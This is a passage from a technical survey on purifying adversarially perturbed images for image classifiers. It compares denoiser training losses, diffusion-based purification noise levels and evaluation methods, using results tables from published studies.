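A reconstruction model can leave part of the attack in the image even when its error curve is flat. The autoencoder's pixel error is the same at ε = 16 as on clean images, yet its accuracy falls from 58.3% to 36.7%. The remaining perturbation barely changes the average error because the error from lost detail is much larger. If lost detail alone gives an error of 9 pixel levels and the remaining perturbation alone gives 2, the combined error is √(81 + 4) = 9.2, only 2% higher than from lost detail alone.

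The comparison can't show how much of this difference comes from estimating the perturbation rather than reconstructing the clean image, because the networks also differ in architecture. The autoencoder lacks the U-Net's lateral connections, so its bottleneck alone may cause its large error on clean images. All the attacks were oblivious, meaning they were generated without knowledge of the defense.

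Bana and colleagues compared noise and image reconstruction more directly, using a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. Their abstract claims recovery from attacks more than four times as large as the best earlier model could handle, with fewer parameters than the classifier VGG-13. The abstract doesn't name the attack, the earlier model or the value of ε, or say which kind of reconstruction did better, so we can't tell from it whether one approach overtakes the other as the perturbation grows, or at what size.

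### Very small perturbations and wide training ranges

*AdvFilter* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) covers a much wider range of perturbation sizes. It attacks 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 40-step PGD at twelve sizes, from 0.0001 to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.03 to 128 pixel levels. It then trains two versions of one U-Net that differ only in the last layer. One outputs a correction to add to the image, which is the estimated noise with its sign reversed. The other outputs a small filter for every pixel, a grid of weights for combining the pixel with its neighbours. A filter with weight 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere leaves the pixel unchanged, and equal weights blur it.

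They tested the networks on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, attacked through a ResNet50 classifier without regard to the defence. The sizes below are in pixel levels, the accuracies are percentages, and all the networks trained on pixel error:

| ε | No defence | Noise estimation | Filtering, all sizes | Filtering, larger sizes only | Filtering, two decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 79.1 | 92.3 |
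| 0.26 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 69.4 | 29.5 |
| 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 52.5 | 3.4 |
| 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 29.8 | 7.4 |
| 25.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 0.1 | 26.9 |

A perturbation of 0.26 levels cuts the undefended classifier's accuracy from 91.3% to 26.8%, but saving the image in an ordinary file removes the perturbation. These files store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding restores the clean value when the change is smaller than half a level. Results for perturbations this small matter only for systems that accept fractional pixel values.

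At every perturbation size, the noise estimator does barely better than no defence. One probable cause is the range of sizes used in training. The three largest sizes add up to 0.9 on the 0-to-1 scale and the other nine to less than 0.1, so about 90% of the pixel error in the training set comes from a quarter of the images. The network can therefore reach a low average loss without learning to estimate perturbations of realistic size. Huang, Guo and colleagues didn't try dividing each image's loss by its ε, which would give the sizes more equal weight.

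Their image-quality figures allow a direct check of the error formula, because a PSNR converts back into an error of 255 · 10^(−PSNR/20) pixel levels:

| ε | Noise estimation: PSNR | Error in levels | Filtering, all sizes: PSNR | Error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 dB | 6.6 | 32.4 dB | 6.1 |
| 7.7 | 29.9 dB | 8.1 | 31.6 dB | 6.7 |
| 25.5 | 24.4 dB | 15.4 | 28.3 dB | 9.8 |
| 76.5 | 16.5 dB | 38.2 | 22.0 dB | 20.2 |

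Both networks have nearly the same error on clean images, but their errors diverge as the perturbation grows. Subtracting the squared clean error from the squared error at ε, dividing by ε² and taking the square root gives r, the fraction of the perturbation left behind. For noise estimation, r is 0.62 at ε = 7.7, 0.54 at 25.5 and 0.49 at 76.5. For filtering, it is 0.36, 0.30 and 0.25. Because r falls as the perturbation grows, the formula describes only the general shape of both curves. At ε = 7.7, the attacked image has a PSNR of at least 30.5 dB before treatment, so the noise estimator's output is further from the original than the attacked image was.

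The filtering network trained on all sizes does better at ε = 76.5 than at ε = 2.6. Huang, Guo and colleagues suspect that very small and very large perturbations have distinctive patterns, while those in between are hard to tell from either. The version trained only on larger sizes does best in this middle range but loses 13.7 points of clean accuracy. In a related test, an output layer trained only on sizes of 25.5, 76.5 and 127.5 gave almost identical results and failed on those same sizes. It probably learned to smooth every image heavily, which removes small perturbations along with some detail but isn't enough for large ones.

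To get the benefits of both, Huang, Guo and colleagues gave the network two decoders, one for small and large perturbations and one for medium ones. For every pixel, they take the largest weight in each decoder's filter as a sign of how much smoothing the decoder thinks necessary. A small network turns these values into a weight W between the two outputs:

x̂ = W · x̂₁ + (1 − W) · x̂₂

This keeps clean accuracy at 92.3%, but the mixing works poorly at perturbation sizes an attacker could put in a file. At ε = 2.6, the medium decoder alone reaches 28.5% accuracy and the mixture only 3.4%. At ε = 0.77, they reach 65.8% and 29.5%. A network that adapts to the perturbation size first has to estimate that size correctly, and this one seems to have treated many attacked images as nearly clean.

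### Why a larger perturbation needs more diffusion noise

A diffusion purifier doesn't need attacked images for training, but its noise level, set by the step t*, has to suit the attack. Writing the attacked image as x + d in the noising formula gives

xₜ* = √ᾱ · x + √ᾱ · d + √(1 − ᾱ) · n

Dividing by √ᾱ puts the image back on its original scale:

x + d + s · n, where s = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ)

Noising therefore amounts to adding noise of standard deviation s to the attacked image. If the perturbation doubles, s must also double to hide it equally well. The table starts from ᾱ = 0.9 at ε = 8 and keeps the ratio of perturbation to noise constant. It uses a common schedule in which the noise rate β rises steadily from 0.1 to 20 as t goes from 0 to 1.

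| ε | s | Noise in pixel levels | ᾱ | t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 | 43 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 85 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 1.33 | 170 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* proves that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as noise increases. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For a single image and its attacked version, the divergence after noising works out as

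‖d‖² / (2s²)

Doubling ε quadruples this number, and doubling s as well returns it to its original value. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8 and s = 0.33, it is still about 54. The noise is much larger than the perturbation in any one pixel, but the small differences add up over 3,072 values. Noise at this level doesn't erase the attack by itself, so much of the removal has to happen in the reverse process.

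The cost of more noise is a larger change to the picture. The same paper proves that, with high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + s · C + γ · Cₛ

Here C grows with the number of pixel values, γ is half the total of β up to t*, and Cₛ limits the size of the network's output. The paper writes s in the equivalent form √(e^(2γ) − 1). The second and third terms increase with t*. If s has to rise in proportion to ε, doubling the perturbation also doubles the second term.

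The limit is very loose because, with s = 0.33, the second term alone allows an error of about 60 levels per pixel value. The first term stays at ‖d‖ however much noise the defender adds, so the inequality shows how noise hurts but not how it helps. The argument that an intermediate t* is best combines this harm with the separate result that noise brings the two distributions closer together.

Measurements on ImageNet confirm that t* has a best value. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists DiffPure's accuracy at three settings of t*. The tests use a ResNet50 classifier and a PGD attack that takes the purifier into account and averages its gradient over 20 random runs. The noise levels in the second column follow from the schedule above.

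| t* | Noise in pixel levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 259 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Raising t* from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 7.6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only 1.1 points. Raising it to 0.4 lowers both, because the purifier then removes the object along with the attack. For a larger ε, the best t* should be higher, towards settings where clean accuracy is already falling. The best robust accuracy that a single t* can reach should therefore decline as attacks grow.

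The perturbation size in this test is uncertain. The caption gives ε = 8, but three adversarially trained classifiers in the same table have exactly the accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues list for ε = 4 under AutoAttack, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong. The effect of t* doesn't depend on which is wrong, as long as all three rows used the same attack.

### Adjusting the noise to the image

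A defender rarely knows ε in advance, so a fixed t* will be too low for some images and too high for others. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets t* separately for each image. It uses a diffusion model to compute the score, which points in the direction where images become more probable. The score's norm (its length) rises with ε, so the method maps it to a noise level that is low for clean images and higher for strongly attacked ones. But the method computes the norm from the attacked image, so an attacker who knows the rule can look for a large perturbation that keeps the norm small.

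Pei and colleagues vary the noise within an image instead. They assume that a perturbation does most harm where the classifier's internal activity is strongest, and apply strong noise only there:

1. Run the incoming image through the classifier and record how strongly each position activates each block of layers.
2. Enlarge these maps to the size of the image, and mark every pixel that exceeds a threshold in at least one map.
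3. Add noise up to a high step t_l in the marked regions and up to a lower step t_s elsewhere.
4. Denoise the marked regions from t_l to t_s. At each step, fill the other regions with the incoming image at the matching noise level, so that the model fits the new content to its surroundings.
5. From t_s down to zero, denoise the whole image as usual.

In step 4, the new content can match the texture around it but still show the wrong thing. An existing remedy adds noise back and repeats the step, here about 20 times. Pei and colleagues replace the repeats with a single jump forward and back, which needs one extra run of the network per step and cuts time and memory by about 90%.

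On ImageNet, with t_l = 0.4 and t_s = 0.2, the method reaches 74.51% clean and 60.06% robust accuracy, while DiffPure reaches at most 48.24% robust accuracy in the same test. Clean accuracy is slightly above DiffPure's at t* = 0.2, even though part of the image receives noise up to 0.4. The threshold controls the same trade-off as t*. Raising the threshold shrinks the marked regions, which improves clean accuracy but leaves more of the perturbation in place.

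The gain on CIFAR-10 is harder to judge because the reported DiffPure results differ. At ε = 8, Pei and colleagues report 59.38% for their method under the adaptive PGD attack and 56.84% for DiffPure with the same classifier, while Nguyen and colleagues report 46.84% for DiffPure. The improvement is therefore either 2.5 or 12.5 points. Both papers list adversarially trained classifiers at about 65 to 66% under PGD, higher than every purifier. An attacker could also target the marking step by changing the classifier's activity so that the strong noise moves away from the perturbation.

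### Using far more noise

NADD, the purifier of Nguyen and colleagues, adds so much noise that the picture is almost invisible, then pulls the result back towards the incoming image. Its best noise level in a CIFAR-10 test is 16. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual, that is about 2,040 pixel levels, compared with 43 for DiffPure at ᾱ = 0.9.

Each step of the reverse process first computes the diffusion model's next image, m. The correction then mixes it with a target x̄, which lies a short random distance from the incoming image:

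new image = (1 − w) · m + w · x̄

The weight w starts high and shrinks as the noise level falls. Below a chosen level (0.585 in most of the tests), w is zero and the diffusion model finishes without guidance. Because x̄ restores most of the information about the picture, the initial noise does little harm to clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tried initial noise levels from 0.5 to 32 at ε = 8. Clean accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy rose until the noise level reached 16 and then declined.

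Hiding the attack still conflicts with keeping the picture, but the balance now depends on the level at which the correction stops. Stopping too late lets the attack back in, and stopping too early lowers clean accuracy. The random distance in x̄ can't remove the attack on its own, because the recommended distance is 0.5 to 0.6. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 intensity levels has a total length of 1.74 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

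On ImageNet at ε = 4, NADD reaches 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.48% and 38.71% for DiffPure. A slower method that runs diffusion eight times reaches 70.74% and 42.15%. NADD's two-point lead over it in robust accuracy is small for a test on 512 images, where chance alone can shift each figure by about four points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, NADD and the region-based method have nearly the same robust accuracy under PGD (59.52% and 59.38%), but the region-based method has higher clean accuracy (93.16% against 90.22%).

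The NADD experiments vary the noise but not the attack, so they don't directly show how NADD behaves as ε grows. The closest evidence comes from a second type of attack, which limits the total length of the perturbation to 0.5 instead of capping the change to each pixel value. The correction should stop at a noise level of 0.434 for this shorter perturbation, compared with 0.585 for the cap of 8. This fits the rule that larger perturbations need more noise, although the two attacks also differ in shape.

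### How to measure the effect of perturbation size

A sweep over ε shows where a defence starts to help, where it fails, and whether two defences really cross. It takes seven steps:

1. Choose sizes that include zero and go well past the training range. For a network trained on 1 to 16, a suitable set is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 32 and 64. The sizes just above 16 show whether performance declines gradually or collapses.
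2. Recompute the attack at every size instead of enlarging one perturbation. PGD's step size has to grow with ε, since seven steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value by only 14. Twenty steps of ε/8 can cover 2.5 times the cap.
3. Round every attacked image to whole pixel values from 0 to 255, unless the real system accepts fractions.
4. Make a control image for each attacked one by adding ε or −ε at random to every pixel value. A defence that handles random noise well may still miss an attack of the same size.
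5. Run the same images with no defence and with each defence. Record the actual average size of d, the pixel error before and after recovery, and the classifier's accuracy.
6. For diffusion purification, repeat the sweep at several values of t*. Choose one value on separate images and use it for every ε. Picking the best t* for each size afterwards would assume a defender who knows the size of the attack.
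7. Repeat the sweep with an adaptive attack.

The errors are easiest to read on a graph of squared error against ε². According to the error formula, each defence should give a straight line that starts at the squared error on clean images and has a slope of r² or q. Suppose a noise estimator has an error of 5 levels at ε = 4 and 7 levels at ε = 8. The squared error rises by 24 while ε² rises by 48, so r² is 0.5 and r is about 0.71. Extending the line back to ε = 0 gives a squared error of 17, or an error of about 4.1 levels. If the measured error on clean images is much higher, the network is probably adding a pattern to images that need no correction.

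A line that bends upwards just past the training range means the estimates have stopped growing with the attack. If a network never outputs more than 16, at least 16 levels of a full-size change remain at ε = 32, and at least 48 remain at ε = 64. A reconstruction model's squared error may stay almost flat while accuracy falls, as happened with the autoencoder. Comparing the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images, as in measure c, separates the surviving perturbation from lost detail.

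Accuracy against the strongest possible attack can't rise with ε, because a larger cap still permits every smaller perturbation. If accuracy rises in a sweep with an adaptive attack, the attack has missed permitted perturbations and needs more steps or a better step size. With an oblivious attack, which targets only the classifier, the rise can be real because larger perturbations may be easier for the defence to recognise. This may explain the filtering network's rise at ε = 76.5.

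## Choosing the training loss: why a closer image can be classified worse

At ε = 4, the U-Net of Liao and colleagues produced images much closer to the originals than their autoencoder did, but the classifier got far more of them wrong. Pixel error counts errors in all directions equally, while a classifier reacts strongly to errors in some directions and barely to errors in most others. The training loss therefore has to penalize errors according to how much they affect the classifier.

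### The arithmetic for a linear classifier

Take the earlier example of a linear unit with 150,528 inputs, and let its output be a class score and all its weights have size 0.01. At ε = 4, a perturbation aligned with the weights shifts the score by 23.6, and random noise of the same size by about 0.06. The aligned shift grows with the number of inputs n and the random one only with √n, so the ratio between them is √n, or about 388 here. A defence that removes 90% of the perturbation leaves a shift of 2.36, which is still 39 times the effect of full-size random noise:

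| Image the classifier receives | Pixel error in levels | PSNR | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, untreated | 4 | 36.1 dB | 23.6 |
| 90% of the perturbation removed | 0.4 | 56.1 dB | 2.36 |
| Perturbation gone, random error of ±4 added | 4 | 36.1 dB | about 0.06 |
| 99% removed, random error of ±8 added | about 8 | 30.1 dB | about 0.24, give or take 0.12 |

The last image is 26 dB worse than the second but affects the score a tenth as much. Reducing the remaining perturbation's effect to that of the random noise would require removing 99.74% of the perturbation.

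The ratio is largest when the weights are equal, and falls from 388 to about 310 if they follow a bell curve. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for linear classifiers in general. For an image of this size, random noise has to be at least 119 times as long as the smallest successful perturbation, on average, before it has more than a 1% chance of changing the label. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) cites an extension of the √n ratio to more general classifiers.

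Niu, Yang and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on a deep network, ResNet-152, in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020). They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs, then removed a chosen share of each known perturbation. Removing half of an FGSM perturbation at ε = 4 or 8 hardly helped. Removing 80% at ε = 8 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Gaussian noise had no obvious effect.

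The linear calculation predicts this result quite well. A fifth of a perturbation at ε = 8 should shift the score about as much as a whole one at ε = 1.6. Under FGSM, the undefended network's accuracy was 16.4% at ε = 1 and 11% at ε = 2.

Niu and colleagues also split PGD perturbations into four bands, one of broad shading and three of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). At ε = 8, removing any single band left accuracy at 2% or less. Keeping only the diagonal detail raised accuracy to 70%, so that part of the perturbation does little harm by itself.

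### Error amplification through the layers

A deep network applies many layers in turn, and each can enlarge what remains of the perturbation. Liao and colleagues measured this by comparing the values inside the classifier for a clean image x and an altered one x̂. If f_l(x) stands for the values at layer l, the relative error there is

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where the bars mean the sum of absolute values. They averaged E_l over 30 images attacked at ε = 16 with four-step FGSM on three networks, and did the same for images with Gaussian noise.

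The U-Net trained on pixel error removed much of the perturbation at the input, but the remaining error grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was far larger than the error from random noise and close to that of the untreated attack. This is called the error amplification effect. Modest growth per layer is enough to cause it. For example, an error that grows by 10% at each of 40 layers ends up 45 times as large.

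Thirty images and one kind of attack make a small sample, but the result explains why the U-Net's accuracy was so low.

### Training through the classifier

Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and its training images and changed only the loss. They tried three alternatives to pixel error:

- The feature loss is ‖g(x̂) − g(x)‖, where g is the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer.
- The logit loss is ‖z(x̂) − z(x)‖, where z stands for the logits, the class scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities.
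- The label loss is −log p(y | x̂), the cross-entropy for the true class y. Only this loss needs labelled images.

In each training step, the recovered image x̂ passes through the classifier, and the gradient of the loss runs back through the classifier to the U-Net. Each step updates only the U-Net's weights. When x̂ is close to the clean image x, their logits differ by roughly J · (x̂ − x), where J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel value. The logit loss therefore penalises an error by its effect on the class scores, not by its size in pixel values.

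These are the accuracies in percent, with Inception v3 as the classifier and attacks that ignore the denoiser:

| Training loss | Clean | On the classifier, ε = 4 | On the classifier, ε = 16 | Transferred, ε = 4 | Transferred, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Features | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
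| Logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Labels | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no denoiser | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |

Replacing the pixel loss with the logit loss raised accuracy at ε = 4 from 20.0% to 75.2%. The logit-trained denoiser also reduced the relative error at the classifier's top layer to close to that of random noise.

The differences among the three classifier-based losses are small. The label-trained denoiser does best of the three against attacks on the classifier itself but worst on clean images. It is more accurate on attacked images at ε = 4 than on clean ones, which is odd for a defence that only removes perturbations. One possible cause is that the FGSM perturbations leak label information. Liao and colleagues chose the logit loss as their default because it balances accuracy on clean and attacked images.

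An entry using feature-trained denoisers won a 2017 defence competition with 107 teams. It used a separate denoiser trained for each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits. Two of the classifiers were adversarially trained, so the win can't be credited to the denoisers alone. An attack designed to account for the denoiser later broke the method.

The advantage of a classifier-based loss isn't limited to adversarial perturbations. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, removed Gaussian noise that the defender had added. Their method makes many noisy copies of an image, denoises and classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation shorter than

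R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.32. If better denoising raises the first to 0.99 and lowers the second to 0.01, R grows to 0.58. The guarantee depends on how often the classifier labels the denoised copies correctly, and only indirectly on how they look.

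Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with squared pixel error and with a "stability loss", the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction on the denoised image and the label it gives the clean image. The stability loss gave better guarantees on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where training from scratch took too much compute, they trained on pixel error first and then fine-tuned with the stability loss, which also gave better guarantees than pixel error alone. A fine-tuned denoiser left strange artefacts in a picture of an elephant that the pixel-trained one did not, but it still gave better guarantees.

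### A helpful perturbation instead of a clean image

The logit-trained denoiser is the one whose estimates had a slope above 1 and moved images further from the originals, so it doesn't restore the clean image.

The logit loss allows this because it compares so few numbers. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits. To a first approximation, a 224 × 224 image can therefore change in at least 149,528 independent directions without changing any of them, so the loss doesn't penalize errors in those directions.

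The logit loss can even reward an error. Suppose an attack changes every pixel value by ε, but the network can detect the perturbation in only half of them. A network trained on pixel error subtracts the perturbation d in that half and leaves the rest alone, so half of the shift in the score remains. A network trained on the logit loss gets a lower loss by subtracting 2d in that half. In the linear case, the overcorrected half then cancels the effect of the untouched half, and the score returns to its clean value. Every pixel value is still wrong by ε, so the PSNR hasn't improved.

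Liao and colleagues conclude that their denoiser removes some of the attack, since its estimates correlate strongly with the true perturbation, and also adds a "favorable perturbation" that makes the image easier to classify.

Some later defences, such as the re-attack of Morimoto and colleagues, try to make a helpful perturbation. Morimoto and colleagues found that the re-attack can restore the right label even when it is almost at right angles to the original attack, so a correct label doesn't prove that the defence has found d. A perturbation meant to help can also fail to do so. *ATAC* (2025) criticises the test-time search for CLIP because it may not move an image's features towards the right class.

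### Combining pixel and classifier losses

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, wanted both a correct label and an accurate estimate of the perturbation. They trained the same DnCNN denoiser in three ways:

- The pixel-only version minimises the pixel error, ‖x̂ − x‖.
- The denoised-smoothing version, adapted from Salman and colleagues, adds a penalty if the classifier's prediction for x̂ differs from its prediction for x.
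- The combined version adds a further penalty. It places the estimated perturbation d̂ = x' − x̂ on the clean image, and requires the classifier to make the same mistake on x + d̂ as on the attacked image x'.

The combined loss is

‖x̂ − x‖ + λ · [CE(f(x̂), f(x)) + CE(f(x + d̂), f(x'))]

where CE is cross-entropy and λ is 0.025. The combined version also trains on cropped images and on images with a patch pasted in from another. For these, it applies the two classifier terms only if the change hasn't altered the classifier's original decisions.

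The training and validation images came from ImageNet, with 3,000 successful attacks for each pairing of three methods (FGSM, PGD and C&W) with five classifiers. One classifier, VGG19, guided the training. These are the results on 28,000 test images:

| | Pixel-only | Denoised smoothing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (total length) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| x̂ gets the clean image's label | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
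| x + d̂ gets the attacked image's label | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |
| Training time per epoch | 850 s | 1,180 s | 2,098 s |

If the images are 224 × 224 with pixels from 0 to 1, the errors amount to about 6 levels per pixel value for the pixel-only denoiser, 13 for denoised smoothing and 9 for the combined version. The pixel-only denoiser has the smallest error but less than half the label agreement of either of the others. The combined version nearly matches denoised smoothing on labels with a third less pixel error, but takes about 2.5 times as long to train as the pixel-only one.

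Varying λ shows how the trade-off works:

| λ | Pixel error | x̂ gets the clean image's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.92 | 47.61% |
| 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% |
| 0.025 | 13.04 | 85.71% |
| 0.05 | 14.85 | 85.56% |

The first small weight on the classifier terms produces most of the gain in agreement and most of the increase in pixel error. Above a weight of 0.025, pixel error continues to rise but agreement no longer improves.

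The choice of guiding classifier also matters. ResNet50 worked about as well as VGG19, but an adversarially trained ResNet50 lowered agreement to 57.88% and pixel error to 10.09. Gong and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy on ordinary images. It is also less easily misled by leftover perturbation, so its loss probably penalizes that perturbation less, which would explain why the result resembles pixel-only training.

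The partial-perturbation test used images with 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the perturbation added. At each level, Gong and colleagues added the estimated perturbation to the clean image and checked whether it misled the classifier as often as the true partial perturbation did. The combined version matched the true perturbation's misleading rate most closely overall, while denoised smoothing greatly overestimated the perturbation. Below 40%, the pixel-only estimates had the smallest pixel error, but at 20% they misled the classifier less often than the true perturbation did.

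They also tried attacks that were not in the training set. The figures are the percentages of recovered images that get the clean image's label:

| Attack | Pixel-only | Denoised smoothing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 84.69 | 92.64 | 94.58 |
| Feature attack, which imitates another image's internal features | 82.90 | 90.75 | 93.25 |
| Wasserstein attack, which limits how far pixel intensity moves across the image | 92.50 | 96.20 | 97.50 |
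| PGD on a classifier that votes over noisy copies, ε = 20 | 68.13 | 70.88 | 76.10 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 9.90 | 71.75 | 71.80 |
| Adaptive PGD on denoiser and classifier together, ε = 20 | 33.20 | 27.27 | 36.29 |

The classifier terms help against every attack computed without the denoiser, by anywhere from a few points to more than 60. Under the adaptive attack, the combined version's lead over pixel-only training shrinks to three points, and denoised smoothing does worse than pixel-only training. A loss that makes the classifier's outputs consistent on known attacks gives little protection against an attacker who can compute gradients through both networks.

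Pixel error can be a poor guide to label agreement. One of the paper's smaller tests varied PGD's step size and whether it began from a random point. The pixel-only denoiser's error stayed between 5.94 and 5.99, but its label agreement ranged from 40% to 61%. The combined version's label agreement stayed between 93% and 95%.

Another experiment reversed the attack directly by running PGD on the attacked image towards its true class, which assumes the defender already knows that class. With 20 steps and a cap of 20 levels, 99.8% of the images returned to their clean label, but their average distance from the clean image grew from 20.60 to 27.53. When the resulting estimate of d was added to the clean image, it reproduced the attacked label only 4.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the combined version.

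### When better reconstruction keeps the attack

Models that reconstruct the whole image show the same conflict. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* compares methods that approximate an image by a product of small arrays. These methods need no training data, and most only fit the incoming image. The paper's own method, TNP, first fits a version shrunk by averaging neighbouring pixels, which weakens the perturbation. It then fits larger versions up to full size, keeping each result close to an enlarged copy of the previous one so that fitting the attacked image doesn't bring the perturbation back.

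The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at ε = 8. The last column shows how much of the attack's effect on the image remains after recovery. It is the paper's PSNR between the recovered clean image and the recovered attacked image, converted into pixel levels.

| Method | PSNR on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving difference in levels |
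|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor ring | 40.58 dB | 94.34% | 0.98% | 4.3 |
| Tensor train | 31.14 dB | 87.30% | 36.13% | 2.8 |
| Quantised tensor train | 29.49 dB | 84.57% | 51.56% | 2.6 |
| Quantised tensor ring | 29.49 dB | 83.40% | 49.41% | 2.6 |
| PuTT | 29.32 dB | 80.86% | 44.14% | 3.2 |
| TNP | 29.06 dB | 82.23% | 55.27% | 2.4 |

The tensor ring reproduces clean images almost perfectly but offers practically no protection. TNP has the lowest fidelity of the six methods and the highest robust accuracy. Losing detail doesn't make a method robust by itself, since PuTT loses almost as much as TNP and its robust accuracy is 11 points lower. The surviving difference predicts robust accuracy better than clean PSNR does, but not perfectly. It is smaller for the tensor train than for PuTT, yet the tensor train has lower robust accuracy.

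Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar effect in diffusion purification. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at ε = 8, a standard diffusion purifier increased the average distance from the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641 and lowered SSIM from 0.965 to 0.796. A version with a deterministic reverse process also increased the distance, to 2.810.

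Most of that distance comes from the purifier's own random numbers. When Liu and Wei fixed them and purified many slightly different versions of one image, the versions' average distance from their centre fell from 1.004 to 0.241. The purifier moves the image a long way but moves the clean and attacked versions to nearly the same place. Its genuine robustness increased with this compression, which pixel error against the clean image can't measure.

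Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) analyze this conflict mathematically in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*. They consider every restoration method whose average distortion is at most D and whose output distribution differs from that of natural images by at most P. The lowest classification error that any such method can reach never rises when D or P increases, because a looser limit still permits every method that the tighter one did. The lowest error could stay the same, however, so the result leaves open whether allowing more distortion helps in a given case.

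They also show that no processing can lower the error of the best possible classifier for the damaged images. Recovery helps only because the classifier is fixed and unsuited to attacked images. In that case, they recommend including classification error in the training objective.

### What each loss buys and costs

A pixel loss needs no classifier, so the denoiser isn't specific to one. The other losses need a classifier that gradients can pass through, but it doesn't have to be the one the denoiser will protect. Liao and colleagues put a denoiser trained through Inception v3 in front of a ResNet and reached 75.8% accuracy at ε = 4 and 71.7% at ε = 16. A denoiser trained through the ResNet itself reached 76.1% and 72.9%. This was a fairly mild test, as the undefended ResNet still scored 63.3% and 38.4%. A denoiser trained on 750 ImageNet classes also raised accuracy on the other 250, from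 15.4% to 73.9% at ε = 4.

If the real classifier is hidden, a builder can train the denoiser through substitute classifiers. Salman and colleagues did this for four commercial image-recognition services, and their fine-tuned denoisers generally gave better guarantees than pixel-trained ones, though they tested on only 100 images. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser needed only one substitute if it was trained on pixels first, but more if it was trained from scratch on the stability loss.

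If people will look at the recovered image, a pixel loss is the safer choice because a moderator or a doctor could mistake an added pattern for part of the picture. A system that serves both a person and a classifier can run two denoisers and show the person the output of the one trained with a pixel loss.

For forensic work, the useful output is the estimated perturbation d̂, which has to be accurate in both size and effect. The combined loss of Gong and colleagues suits this best. They estimated the perturbation from a PGD attack on AlexNet, a classifier absent from training, and compared it with a library of known attacks. The closest match was PGD on VGG19, the most similar network in the library. The estimates also worked as attacks on four other classifiers, succeeding 77.5% to 90% of the time. They worked less well for the Wasserstein attack, where 97.5% of the recovered images had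 the right label but the estimate reproduced the attacked label only 37.5% of the time. *SHERLOC* (2026) instead infers an attacker's properties statistically from observed attacks, and is not limited to images.

### Reporting fidelity and accuracy together

An evaluator can make a divergence visible with five measurements on the same images:

1. Include the figures for the untreated attacked images. In the CIFAR-10 test of Gong and colleagues, the perturbation could be at most 1.74 long. The pixel-only denoiser had an error of 0.94 and 9.90% label agreement, while denoised smoothing had an error of 4.50 and 71.75% agreement. Without the 1.74, a reader can't see that the second denoiser moved the images further than the attack could have.
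2. Compare the recovered clean and attacked images with each other, as in the tensor-network table.
3. Make a control image by flipping the sign of the error x̂ − x at random in each pixel value and adding the result to the clean image. The control has the same PSNR as the recovered image, apart from any clipping. If the classifier labels 75% of the controls correctly but only 20% of the recovered images, the pattern of the errors is to blame and not their size.
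4. Report the relative error E_l at the input and at the classifier's last layer, for both the recovered images and the controls.
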